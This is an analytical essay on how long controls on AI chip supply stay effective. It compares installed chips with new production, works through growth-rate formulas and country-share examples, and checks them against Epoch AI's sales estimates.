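# Installed chips and new production: how long controls on AI chip supply keep their force

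## What chip supply controls reach and what they leave alone

Controls on AI chip supply are rules about who may make, sell or buy the processors used to train and run large AI models. The United States has restricted sales of these processors to China since October 2022, and researchers have proposed worldwide rules. Most of these rules apply when chips are made or sold. A rule written after a chip has been installed in a data centre usually leaves it there, and millions are already installed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025.

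One view is that controls on chip supply can soon achieve a great deal, because computing power grows so fast that within a year or two, chips delivered after the rule provide more of the total than older ones. To judge this view, we need to know what people count when they count AI chips.

### Counting chips

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built to do many simple arithmetic operations at once. Training a neural network consists mostly of such operations, as does inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. The best-known examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A good gaming card does similar arithmetic but exchanges data with other chips far more slowly. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) gives 900 gigabytes a second for Nvidia's H100 and 64 for the RTX 4090, a gaming card. Slow links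 are a considerable disadvantage in large training runs, which spread one model over thousands of chips that constantly swap intermediate results.

The line between the chips that supply controls cover and those they don't is partly a convention. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) relies on the criteria in the US export rules, which are total performance, performance density and whether the maker markets the chip for data centres. US officials had to revise their first version of those criteria.

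Chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of total computing power. Analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's peak. A chip twice as fast as the H100 by this measure counts as 2 H100e, and an older chip a quarter as fast counts as 0.25.

H100e is a convenient but rather crude unit because it counts only peak speed, and chips in use run slower than that. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) assumed that chips would reach 30% of their peak when they priced a very large training run. Memory can also hold a chip back. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) note that the ratio of arithmetic operations to memory operations helps determine whether a system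 spends its time calculating or waiting for data, and that the links between chips limit what a large cluster can do. H100e figures account for none of these limits, nor for software. Developers design today's AI architectures around existing graphics processors, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) observes, so an unfamiliar chip with the same peak speed may well do less useful work, at least at first.

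### Stock and flow

The stock, or installed base, is all the AI computing power installed and usable at a given date. The flow is the computing power that makers produce and deliver in a period, such as a year.

Suppose the world has 10 million H100e on 1 January, when a rule on new chips takes effect. Over the year, makers deliver another 15 million and nobody scraps any. The stock ends the year at 25 million, a growth factor of 2.5, and the rule covers 15 million of the 25 million, or 60%. If the stock grows by the same factor again, it reaches 62.5 million. The original 10 million are all still running, but they now make up 16% of the total.

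The rule covers less of the stock when growth is slower. If the makers deliver only 3 million H100e in the first year, so that the stock grows by a factor of 1.3 a year, the rule covers 23% of it after one year and 41% after two.

The controllable share, the part of the stock that a rule covers, also depends on who supplies the chips. If a maker outside the rule's reach supplied a third of the 15 million H100e in the fast-growing case, the controllable share after one year would be 40% instead of 60%. In every case, the exempt 10 million H100e remain in use. Their share of the stock falls but their amount stays the same, which matters for several of the objections below.

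### Why the rules act on production

Installed chips belong to many owners in many places, but new ones pass through very few companies. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, and a foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs, manufactures it on silicon wafers. A packaging plant then joins it to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds it data.

The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Sastry and colleagues cite figures for 2020 in which TSMC had about 90% of contract manufacturing at the finest scales and Samsung had the rest. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest circuit patterns with light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the HBM.

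Chip design seems to be becoming less concentrated. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre graphics processors at over 90%, using figures from 2021 and 2023. Epoch AI's count to late 2025 gives Nvidia about half of the units across the five largest designers, though it also includes other types of chip. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* still assumes that Nvidia accounts for about 80% of computing capacity. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) names Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI among the companies with their own chip projects. However, having more designers does not increase the number of foundries. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, found that company leaders consistently name chip manufacturing as the limit on their expansion. CNAS (2026) quotes an executive at Broadcom, which designs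 Google's chips, calling TSMC's capacity a bottleneck.

Anyone shut out of this supply chain will be slow to replace it, because a new chip plant typically takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A rule can also be narrow enough to leave most chips alone. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

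### Three kinds of control

A denial control keeps new chips from one country or buyer while others go on buying. The main real-world example is the American export controls of October 2022. Nvidia responded with variants for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, which the US government banned a year later, according to Epoch AI. The controls stopped deliveries but left Chinese companies with the chips they had already bought.

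A production cap would limit how many AI chips the whole world makes, but no such cap exists. In the version that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, governments would agree on what counts as a high-performance AI chip and allot quotas to the producing countries, whose regulators would license each manufacturer. The proposal is modelled on the yearly quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled substances and on the output agreements of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. Manufacturers would log every batch of wafers so that inspectors could compare the logs with factory output, and a firm that broke its quota could lose its licence or its access to lithography tools. Governments could adjust the quotas in response to "hardware stockpiles", among other things, but the quotas would not affect chips already made.

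Under conditional supply, makers may sell only chips with required features, or only to buyers who accept certain obligations. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would let the chip run only if its firmware (the low-level software that operates the hardware) was valid and current. Where the rules require it, the chip would also need an operating licence, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build a version secure enough to trust. Part of the motive is that outright denial is weak, since buyers can evade export controls through shell companies, as CNAS (2024) said when announcing a later working paper.

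Under conditional supply, a software update could in principle bring some installed chips under a rule, provided that their owners install it and keep it. According to a RAND analysis cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), H100s already contain counters of operations and memory traffic that regulators could adapt. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a firmware off-switch that relies on security hardware in existing chips. Shavit notes that manufacturers have already signed firmware without such functions, so a chip also needs a way to reject older versions. A sophisticated physical attack on a single weak point may also defeat firmware, so *Embedded Off-Switches* favors thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, though only future generations of chips can have these.

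*Hardware-Level Governance* cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to deploy widely enough. That deployment period looks long next to the worked example, in which a growth factor of 2.5 would reduce chips that predate the start of deployment to under 3% of the stock after four years. Either the estimate allows for much slower growth, or it allows for manufacturers adding the mechanism to their products only gradually. A chip made without the mechanism counts as an old chip here, whatever its date.

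### The compute reserve

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors including staff of OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, discussed a scheme that mixes these types. They first considered a plain yearly quota on AI chips and listed its faults. It would raise prices, above all for users who already struggle to pay them. It would probably cut chipmakers' profits and so provoke their lasting opposition. It would also discourage investment in chip plants, which take years to build if governments later want more chips. On its own, it would not let governments choose who gets the chips, except by pricing some buyers out.

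Their alternative is a "compute reserve". A government, or several together, would buy most or all of the cutting-edge AI chips from the leading manufacturers at market price, then resell them or rent out computing time on them at whatever pace it chose. The manufacturers would still sell everything they produced, so they would still have a reason to build new plants. The reserve could refuse to supply large numbers of chips to buyers it had not vetted.

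In one illustration, the reserve reviews the evidence every six months. If it finds that AI is advancing somewhat too fast for society to adapt, it might fill only half of each order from the past six months and hold the rest for at least six more months. Meanwhile, it could recover some of its costs by letting customers use the held chips for graphics rendering or less risky AI work.

According to a footnote, the reserve would slow AI progress but not reverse it, because total computing power would continue to rise and the reserve would "not affect access to existing compute". It also would not directly affect algorithms or data.

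The authors themselves raise most of the objections to the reserve. It needs a great deal of public money at the start, would probably raise chip prices, and gives sweeping power to whoever runs it. They offer it as an illustration and say they disagree among themselves about whether any of the paper's mechanisms would be desirable. A further difficulty is that holding back new chips prolongs the importance of the chips the reserve does not cover. In the worked example, if the reserve releases only half of the 15 million new H100e, the exempt chips make up 57% of the usable stock at the end of the year instead of 40%.

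### Who made the argument, and who doubted it

The case for controlling chips rests on their being physical and countable. Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* traces this point to OpenAI researchers in 2020. Shavit's 2023 paper cautiously makes the narrower claim that chips made before a rule will soon matter little.

Shavit, then at Harvard University, designed a way to verify limits on large training runs. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a trace of the model in its memory, inspectors would check a random sample of chips, and a register would track every chip from the factory onward. He conceded that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to retrofit or even find them. He added, "These older chips' importance may gradually decrease with Moore's Law."

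That claim is modest, since Moore's Law concerns the improvement of each new chip, while the full stock-versus-flow argument also depends on makers producing more chips every year. Shavit gives no date either. He adds that the unmonitored chips, together with consumer hardware, set a lower limit on the size of training run that inspectors can reliably detect, and he urges an early start because earlier hardware measures will cover more chips. In the worked example, a rule that arrives a year late exempts 25 million H100e instead of 10 million. The controllable share two years after the rule starts is 84% in both cases, so the share alone doesn't show that the late rule leaves two and a half times as much hardware beyond its reach.

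The two policy papers of early 2024 do not go further than Shavit. The published summary of *Secure, Governable Chips* does not claim that older chips matter less over time. It argues for starting early because development takes years and regulators can leave a feature unused until they need it. Sastry and colleagues come closest when they warn that hardware progress would make the chips held in a reserve less valuable over time. Shavit had the same mechanism in mind, but they treat it as a drawback of the reserve and not as a reason to dismiss the chips already in use.

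The "year or two" follows from adding a growth rate. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* cites an Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia's capacity to supply leading chips has doubled every ten months, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. If the whole stock grows at that pace and nobody retires any chips, those made after the rule takes effect will make up 56% of the stock after one year and 81% after two.

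Several writers doubt that we can conclude much from such percentages. BlueDot Impact's *Primer on AI chips* argues that chip regulation can only work temporarily, because a model of a given ability needs fewer and less sophisticated chips each year, though it says the time gained may be crucial for safety. On this view, the old stock shrinks as a share of the total while the models it can train get better. Sastry and colleagues accept the trend and say the disagreement is about whether relative or absolute capability matters more. If the danger comes from the most advanced models of the day, those will probably keep needing very large amounts of new hardware, but if it comes from models that reach some fixed level of ability, the exempt chips will eventually be enough to train them.

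In a passage on supply shortages, the *International AI Safety Report* says that major AI companies can keep increasing their computing power in the near term by taking a larger share of existing chips. A developer with enough money could therefore keep adding computing power for a while after a cap on new production, leaving fewer chips for other users.

*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if AI takes off quickly, the location of the chips is already settled, because policies on building plants and power supply take effect over a decade and not before 2028. This is persuasive for policies on building plants, but less so for denial controls and compute reserves, which govern who may buy the output of existing plants. If growth is fast enough, that output can exceed the whole earlier stock of chips within a year.

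Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes the premise that governments control the flow of new chips. It describes gaps in enforcement, developers who adapt their algorithms, and a grey market growing faster than the regulatory apparatus meant to contain it. Smuggled chips are new but outside government control, so a large enough grey market would defeat the argument that controls keep their force, even while the stock of chips kept growing quickly.

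The argument that new chips dilute the old stock does not help with the strictest policy under discussion, a worldwide halt to frontier AI development. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build the capacity for such a halt, and they list the state of the computing stock among the questions that still need research. If a halt also stopped chip production, no new chips would arrive to dilute the old ones. Barnett and Scher ask which computing power governments would then have to monitor, and this would include chips made before any rule existed.

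## The arithmetic of old and new chips

The claim that new chips dominate within a year or two rests on the following calculation. In the worked example, the stock starts at 10 million H100e and grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, and nobody retires any chips. The old chips' share of the stock is then 1/2.5, or 40%, after one year and 1/2.5², or 16%, after two, and it keeps falling by a factor of 2.5 each year.

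For a growth factor g, and T years after the rule takes effect:

old share = 1/g^T, also written g^(−T)

new share = 1 − g^(−T)

The starting size cancels out, so the shares are the same whether the world began with 1 million H100e or 100 million. T doesn't have to be a whole number. Six months into the example, new chips make up 37% of the stock.

New chips make up half of the stock after one doubling time, when g^T equals 2. They make up three quarters after two doubling times and seven eighths after three.

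| Growth factor (g) | Doubling time | New share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 7 months | 70% | 91% | 97% |
| 2.5 | 9 months | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 1.5 | 21 months | 33% | 56% | 70% |
| 1.2 | 46 months | 17% | 31% | 42% |

Epoch AI estimated the factor of 3.3 from chip sales since 2022, and in October 2026 it found a factor of 2.5 for sales since 2024. The factors of 1.5 and 1.2 illustrate slower growth.

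Whether "a year or two" is right depends on what share of the stock new chips must make up. For them to be the majority within one year, the stock must at least double each year. For a majority within two years, an annual growth factor of 1.41 is enough, which is far below either estimate. For new chips to make up 90% of the stock within two years, the factor must be at least 3.16, which only the higher estimate, 3.3, meets.

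Epoch AI has used the same step to limit how much resale could inflate its estimate of the total computing power of Nvidia chips, in which some chips might be counted twice, once with their first owner and again with a second. It reasoned that if the average chip stays in a data centre for three years before resale, and the total grows by a factor of 2.3 a year, second-hand sales contribute less than 1/2.3³, or about one twelfth, of the total.

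The same analysis found that an older generation of Nvidia chips tends to fall below half of the total around four years after its introduction. A growth factor of 2.3 implies only ten months, but the formula measures from the point when additions to the old group stop, while the four years include the time after launch when Nvidia is still selling the generation.

### Adding retirement

Chips fail, and owners switch some of them off. If owners retire 10% of the old chips each year, the 10 million H100e in the example fall to 9 million after one year and 8.1 million after two. Provided that the total still grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, the old share is 36% after one year instead of 40%, and 13% after two instead of 16%. With a retirement rate d, the formula becomes:

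old share = ((1 − d)/g)^T

Retirement therefore lowers the share of old chips just as faster growth does. A stock that each year grows by a factor of 1.2 and loses 20% of its chips has the same mix of old and new as one that grows by 1.5 and loses none, because 1.2/0.8 is 1.5. With growth of 1.2, this retirement rate cuts the time for new chips to reach half the stock from 46 months to 21. Retirement adds much less when growth is fast. At a growth factor of 2.5, a 20% retirement rate raises the new share after one year from 60% to 68%.

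In this formula, g is the growth of the total after retirements. With 10% retirement, makers have to deliver 16 million H100e in the first year of the example instead of 15 million, because 1 million replace what owners have scrapped. Analysts usually estimate growth from sales, which does not overstate g when growth is steady. If deliveries grow by the same factor every year and owners always retire the same fraction, the stock eventually grows by that factor too, although it is smaller than it would be without retirements. Epoch AI tested its Nvidia estimate with assumed mean lifetimes of three and nine years as well as its default of five. Growth was a factor of 2.3 a year in each case, while the total was 3 × 10^21 operations per second with three-year lifetimes and 4 × 10^21 with nine-year ones.

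A constant retirement rate is a simplification, since chips of different ages probably don't fail at the same rate. Epoch AI instead assumed lifetimes spread around the mean with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. With a mean of five years, fewer than 3% of chips would fail in their first two years of use. Most chips in a fast-growing stock are less than two years old, so a constant rate overstates how many of them retire. Even if every chip kept running, those more than five years old would make up only 1% of the stock at a growth factor of 2.5, compared with 40% at 1.2.

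### One country's share

A denial control aims at a single country's computing power, so its effect depends on how much of the new supply that country still gets. Let s0 be the country's share of the world stock when the control begins, and let u be its share of everything delivered afterwards, from permitted sales, smuggling and its own factories together. After T years, old chips make up g^(−T) of the world stock, and the country owns s0 of them. New chips make up the remaining 1 − g^(−T), and it owns u of those. Adding the two parts gives:

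country's share = s0·g^(−T) + u·(1 − g^(−T)) = u + (s0 − u)·g^(−T)

The country's share of installed chips moves towards its share of new production, and the gap between the two shrinks by a factor of g every year.

Suppose the country starts with 1 million of the world's 10 million H100e, or 10%, the control cuts its share of new deliveries to 4%, and the growth factor is 2.5. In the first year it receives 4% of 15 million, or 600,000, and ends with 1.6 million out of 25 million, which is 6.4%. In the second year it receives 4% of 37.5 million, or 1.5 million, and ends with 3.1 million out of 62.5 million, or about 5%. Its share therefore falls by about 5 of the 6 percentage points between 10% and 4% within two years.

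If the country instead gets 25% of new deliveries, perhaps because its own factories expand quickly, the same growth raises its overall share to 19% after one year and 22.6% after two. Because new supply soon matters most, a control is powerful if it keeps the country's share of new deliveries low, but if it fails, the country's overall share can grow just as quickly.

The table gives the share held by a country that starts with 10% of the stock.

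| Share of new deliveries | g = 2.5, after 1 year | g = 2.5, after 2 years | g = 1.2, after 1 year | g = 1.2, after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 6.9% |
| 4% | 6.4% | 5.0% | 9.0% | 8.2% |
| 25% | 19.0% | 22.6% | 12.5% | 14.6% |

Slow growth protects a country's starting position. At a growth factor of 1.2, a country that receives no new chips still has 6.9% after two years.

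The formula applies to companies as well as countries. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing their computing power faster than the world as a whole. In the first year, a holder's computing power grows by a factor of 1 + (u/s0)(g − 1), which exceeds g only if u is larger than s0. The two companies must therefore be getting a larger share of new chips than their share of the stock. A company with 5% of the stock that grew 3.5-fold while the world grew 2.5-fold would need 8.3% of that year's new chips. Epoch AI expects that the top companies may hold a much larger share of the world's computing power within a few years, and that their growth would then depend more directly on total production. The formula also implies this dependence, because a holder's share of the stock can keep rising only while its share of new chips is higher, and no holder can receive more than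 100% of new chips.

The controllable share is a special case in which s0 is zero, because the rule covers no chips at the start, and u is the proportion of new chips that come from suppliers the rule reaches. If the rule misses a third of new chips, as in the earlier case, the controllable share rises from 40% after one year to 56% after two and 62% after three, but it never exceeds two thirds, however fast the stock grows.

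### What the formulas take for granted

Both formulas assume that the stock grows steadily, but the published estimates mostly describe sales. Epoch AI fitted its factor of 3.3 to the computing power sold each quarter, then presented it as the growth of total capacity. The two rates agree if sales have grown steadily for several years, but growth of the stock lags behind a change in sales growth. If sales had long grown by a factor of 3.3 a year and then slowed to 2.5, the stock would grow by a factor of 2.7 in the first year after the slowdown and 2.6 in the second. New chips would make up 64% of the stock after one year, slightly more than the 60% in the table. If sales growth sped up instead, the table would overstate the share of new chips. If sales were flat or falling, the assumption of steady growth would fail, because the stock's growth factor would drop every year.

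The control must also not change the growth factor. A denial control on one country roughly meets this condition if other buyers take the chips the country would have bought. A production cap doesn't meet it, because its purpose is to slow growth. If a cap cut the growth factor from 2.5 to 1.5, chips made under it would take 21 months, instead of nine, to make up half of the stock.

H100e measures only peak speed, so old chips may be worth less in large training runs than their share suggests. A cluster that mixes several generations is also likely to do less work than its H100e total implies, which hurts a country that has to combine old stock with whatever it can still buy.

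There is also a delay between sale and use, which Epoch AI assumed to be three months. At a growth factor of 2.5, a fifth of all the computing power ever sold is therefore not yet in use. For a rule that applies at the point of sale, chips that have already been sold but are not yet in use count as old. New chips would make up only 50% of the working stock after one year instead of 60%, and 80% after two instead of 84%. The delay postpones the control's effect by three months in total.

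The arithmetic assumes that the control holds for the whole period, so that u stays constant. Smuggling raises u, and so does every licence that a government grants later. A rule on new chips may also not cover the resale of used ones. If the world stock grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, chips more than three years old make up at most 6.4% of it, but a country with a 5% share could more than double its holdings by buying them all.

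The country formula also assumes that every owner retires chips at the same rate. A country under a denial control has a reason to run its chips for longer, because it can't easily replace them. If everyone retires 20% of old chips a year, the country that started with 10% of the stock and gets 4% of deliveries has 5.9% after one year at a growth factor of 2.5. If it alone retires none, it has 6.7%. At a growth factor of 1.2, the shares are 8.0% and 9.6%. Longer use therefore weakens a control most when growth is slow, which is also when the control is already weaker.

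### A falling share is not a falling amount

The main objection to the whole argument is that a country's share is the wrong measure, even if the arithmetic is right. In the example, the country's share fell from 10% to 5% in two years, but its stock grew from 1 million to 3.1 million H100e. Had the control stopped every delivery, its share would have fallen to 1.6%, and it would still have had the original million.

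The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a world total of over 15 million H100e in January 2026, so a country with a 10% share would have had about 1.5 million. Sastry and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2 × 10^25 operations. On their assumptions about the H100's speed and use, 150,000 H100s, a tenth of the country's stock, could repeat that training in about five days if the country linked them into one cluster.

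Better algorithms let old chips do more useful work. If researchers halve the operations needed for a given result each year, a country with a fixed stock of 1 million H100e can do after two years what would have taken 4 million at the start. Retirement offsets only part of this gain. If 20% of chips are retired each year while efficiency doubles, the remaining chips still do 1.6 times as much useful work as the whole stock did the year before.

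*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes two effects of improvements in compute efficiency. The access effect lets more actors reach a given level of performance as the cost of reaching it falls. The performance effect gives every actor a better result for the same investment. In the paper's example, a large investor is the first to train a model with some capability X. Further improvements later let an actor with a moderate budget train one too, and let the large investor reach a substantially higher level of performance.

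If everyone uses the same algorithms, a gain in efficiency multiplies every chip's useful output by the same number, so each country's share of the total stays the same. If a country's share of the world's computing power falls from 10% to 5%, its share of useful output falls by the same amount. The country can do more than before, but less relative to countries that kept buying chips.

The reply is weaker if the country under the control improves its algorithms faster than others do. Sastry and colleagues grant that restrictions could encourage research into more efficient algorithms, but note that the incentives for it are already very strong. They add that computing power arguably drives algorithmic progress, since it lets researchers test more designs and see which ones work at scale. If so, developers with more chips would tend to find improvements first, and could extend their lead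 by keeping them secret.

One more example shows how far apart shares and amounts can be. Suppose that algorithms double in efficiency every year, a round number chosen for illustration, and that a certain capability would need 45 million H100e with today's algorithms. At the start, the country has 1 million H100e and the rest of the world 9 million. The stock grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. The rest of the world reaches the capability after about one year, when it has some 22.5 million H100e and each does twice as much. The country's own date depends on the control:

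| Country's share of new deliveries | Time until it reaches the capability |
|---|---|
| 10% (no control) | 2.4 years |
| 4% | 2.9 years |
| 0% | 5.5 years |

A control that cuts the country's share of new chips from 10% to 4% halves its share of installed chips within two years, but delays the capability by only about six months. The delay is short because the country still receives 4% of a fast-growing supply. With chips multiplying by 2.5 a year and algorithmic efficiency doubling, useful computing power grows fivefold a year, so halving it sets a country back by only about five months. Fast growth makes a control reduce the country's share sooner, but it also shortens the delay caused by a given loss of share. Stopping deliveries altogether would delay the country by about three years, because only better algorithms would then increase its useful computing power.

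### Which aims depend on shares

If the aim is to keep a rival behind the most advanced developers, the reply is right and the formulas measure roughly the right thing, as long as larger training runs keep producing better models. Sastry and colleagues warn that control over the most capable models could weaken if scaling brings diminishing returns, or if developers learn to spread training across many small sites.

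The objection is right when the aim is to stop a country or group from ever reaching a fixed level of capability. A control then delays them, and the length of the delay depends on how far the capability's requirements exceed what the old chips can do. In some cases the old chips are already enough. Sastry and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts how proteins fold, which needed fewer than 10^23 operations to train. A thousand H100s could do that in about four days. They conclude that controlling computing power is suited to addressing risks from a few very large general models, and that specialized models need other policies.

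Old chips can also run or adapt models that they could never have trained. Sastry and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers spent $200 and used a single graphics processor to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, Meta's publicly available model. A country that can download such a model can therefore misuse it without getting any new chips.

Absolute numbers also matter for rules that require security features on every chip. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* lists "legacy compute" among the challenges for such features, because existing chips need to be replaced or retrofitted, which becomes harder as more are made. A regulator who wants to rule out any secret training run above a fixed size has to count the chips outside the system, because even 6% of the total may still be enough for such a run.

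Holding a larger share of computing power can also help against a fixed danger when defence benefits from computing power. Sastry and colleagues expect hardware that regulators can't usefully control to be able to do more over time, and they suggest giving some of the larger, controllable supply to defensive uses such as protecting computer networks. A country with 95% of the world's computing power could search for software flaws on a far larger scale than an attacker with 5%. This works only if the defender finds and repairs the flaws first, and a smaller share may not hinder an attacker much if a single success is enough.

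## What sales records show about the age of the stock

The formulas use a growth factor, but chip companies don't publish one, and most don't say how many AI chips they sell. The fullest public record is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that estimates how much computing power Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei deliver each quarter. The estimates start in 2022 for Nvidia, late 2022 for Google and 2024 for the other three.

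### From revenue to chips

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes the method, which works best for Nvidia. The method splits the revenue that Nvidia reports for computing hardware among chip models, using executives' comments on earnings calls. It then divides each model's revenue by its estimated average price to get the number of chips, and converts that number into H100e. For example, the paper attributes about $19.3 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to the B200, a chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. At about $37,000 each, that is 521,000 chips. Each counts as 2.53 H100e, for a total of 1.32 million H100e.

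Prices and product mix are uncertain, so the researchers give each a range of plausible values and repeat the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges. They report the median and a 90% interval, which for these B200s is 1.12 to 1.54 million H100e. According to Epoch AI, most intervals in the database extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the median.

Nvidia has disclosed enough to check the result. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwell chips, not counting sales to China. The estimates by You and colleagues were 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. If Huang is right, these estimates include too few of the newest chips, and the stock is slightly younger than they suggest.

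Google's TPUs are harder to count, because Google buys them from Broadcom and neither company discloses the number. The researchers start with Broadcom's revenue from AI chips and subtract revenue from networking equipment and other customers. They divide the rest by an estimated price per TPU, based on what each one costs to make and Broadcom's profit margin. At a 60% margin, for example, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. The main weakness of this method is uncertainty about how many TPUs of each generation were sold. In January 2026 the researchers revised their assumptions, mainly about when Google had moved from one generation to the next, and the estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5% while their estimated computing power rose by 36%.

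AMD reports sales of its AI chips and server processors together, so the researchers rely heavily on its statement that it sold more than $5 billion of AI chips in 2024.

Epoch AI has no revenue figure for Amazon's chips, so it starts from two data-centre sites that Amazon built for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. These sites hold an estimated 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI assumes that this is about half of all Trainium2 chips, which gives a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. It has less confidence in this estimate than in any of its others.

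For Huawei, You et al. combine outside analysts' estimates, which differ. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 AI chips, and the research firm SemiAnalysis put it at about 805,000. The researchers settled on 800,000 because SemiAnalysis gave far more detail.

### Why the growth estimates differ

Epoch AI has published several growth factors, which measure different things over different years. The lowest is 2.3 a year since 2019, with a 90% interval of 2.2 to 2.5. It covers only Nvidia chips and uses data to the end of 2024. Epoch AI measured the installed total in 16-bit operations and deducted chips it assumed had failed.

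Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 for the factor of 3.3, which covers quarterly sales by all five designers since 2022. The factor of 2.5, from October 2026, covers only quarterly sales since 2024. Epoch AI contrasts it with a factor of roughly 6 in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and Nvidia was selling the new H100.

That surge accounts for much of the difference between 3.3 and 2.5. The 28 January 2026 edition of Epoch AI's sales table shows that 5.9 times as much computing power was sold in the last quarter of 2023 as in the same quarter a year earlier. A trend fitted only to the quarters from early 2024 to September 2025 gives growth of 2.7 times a year.

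The 3.3 figure is also uncertain. The same kind of fit to the table's complete quarters gives 3.9, and it falls to 3.4 only if the unfinished last quarter of 2025 is included. Part of the measured growth arises because Amazon, AMD and Huawei enter the table only in 2024. Without them, the fit to complete quarters gives 3.5. Epoch AI says that these companies made up less than 10% of chip production then and that the effect on growth is likely minimal, but in the table they account for 25% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024.

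For a rule that takes effect now, the 2.5 figure is the better guide because it leaves out the surge of 2023. Epoch AI found some evidence that growth has since slowed further, but it was not statistically significant, and any slowdown may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had just begun to ship its next generation, Rubin, and had recorded no revenue from it by July 2026.

Sales of a single product can jump from one quarter to the next. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e. That is 2.5 times the January table's figure for the third quarter of 2025, although the number of chips was almost the same, at around 800,000. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026) reports that Broadcom's AI chip revenue was 3.2 times that of a year earlier. This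 figure includes networking equipment and other customers' chips, but the market doesn't appear to be slowing down.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, while the computing power added that year was 2.7 times what was added in 2024. The stock grew faster than the additions because it was still small relative to the surge in new computing power. An estimate from November 2026 is that total capacity grows by a factor of 2.6 in a year.

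*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The number of chips in them and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6. That is the same rate as recent sales, but it describes the largest machines, and the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of capacity. The largest machine can grow quickly while total capacity grows slowly if companies concentrate their chips in fewer places.

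OpenAI's computing power grew faster than any of these. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 103,000 H100e in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025.

| What is counted | Period | Growth factor per year | New share after one year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed Nvidia chips, after failures | 2019–2024 | 2.3 | 57% |
| Quarterly sales, five designers | since 2022 | 3.3 | 70% |
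| Quarterly sales, five designers | since 2024 | 2.5 | 60% |
| World stock | 2025 | 3 | 67% |
| Total capacity | year to late 2026 | 2.6 | 62% |
| Leading supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.5 | does not apply |
| OpenAI's computing power | 2023–2025 | 4 | 75% |

In every estimate of world or Nvidia totals, new chips make up between 57% and 70% of the stock after one year. The share is higher for OpenAI, so a rule on new chips would cover most of a fast-growing developer's hardware sooner than it would cover most of the world's.

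### How much of the stock was new

The formula can be checked against actual sales in the quarterly table. Its median estimates add up to 16.5 million H100e sold between January 2022 and September 2025. Makers sold 11.6 million of these, or 70%, in the last four quarters. If a worldwide rule had taken effect on 1 October 2024 without changing sales, it would have covered 70% of the stock a year later, assuming no chips were retired.

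The table omits everything sold before 2022, which makes the stock look younger than it was. Epoch AI's older analysis can fill most of this gap. It estimates Nvidia's installed total at the end of 2021 at about 3.3 × 10^20 operations per second, or 330,000 H100e. The comparison below shows the new share in September 2025 for three possible starting dates, with and without those older chips.

| Rule takes effect | New share, from sales since 2022 | With older Nvidia chips added | Formula, g = 3.3 | Formula, g = 2.5 |
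|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2024 | 70% | 69% | 70% | 60% |
| 1 October 2023 | 94% | 92% | 91% | 84% |
| 1 October 2022 | 99% | 97% | 97% | 94% |

Epoch AI fitted the 3.3 factor to largely the same sales, so the close match with that column is not independent evidence. The match does suggest that the formula's assumption of steady growth caused little error in these years, even though sales grew very unevenly.

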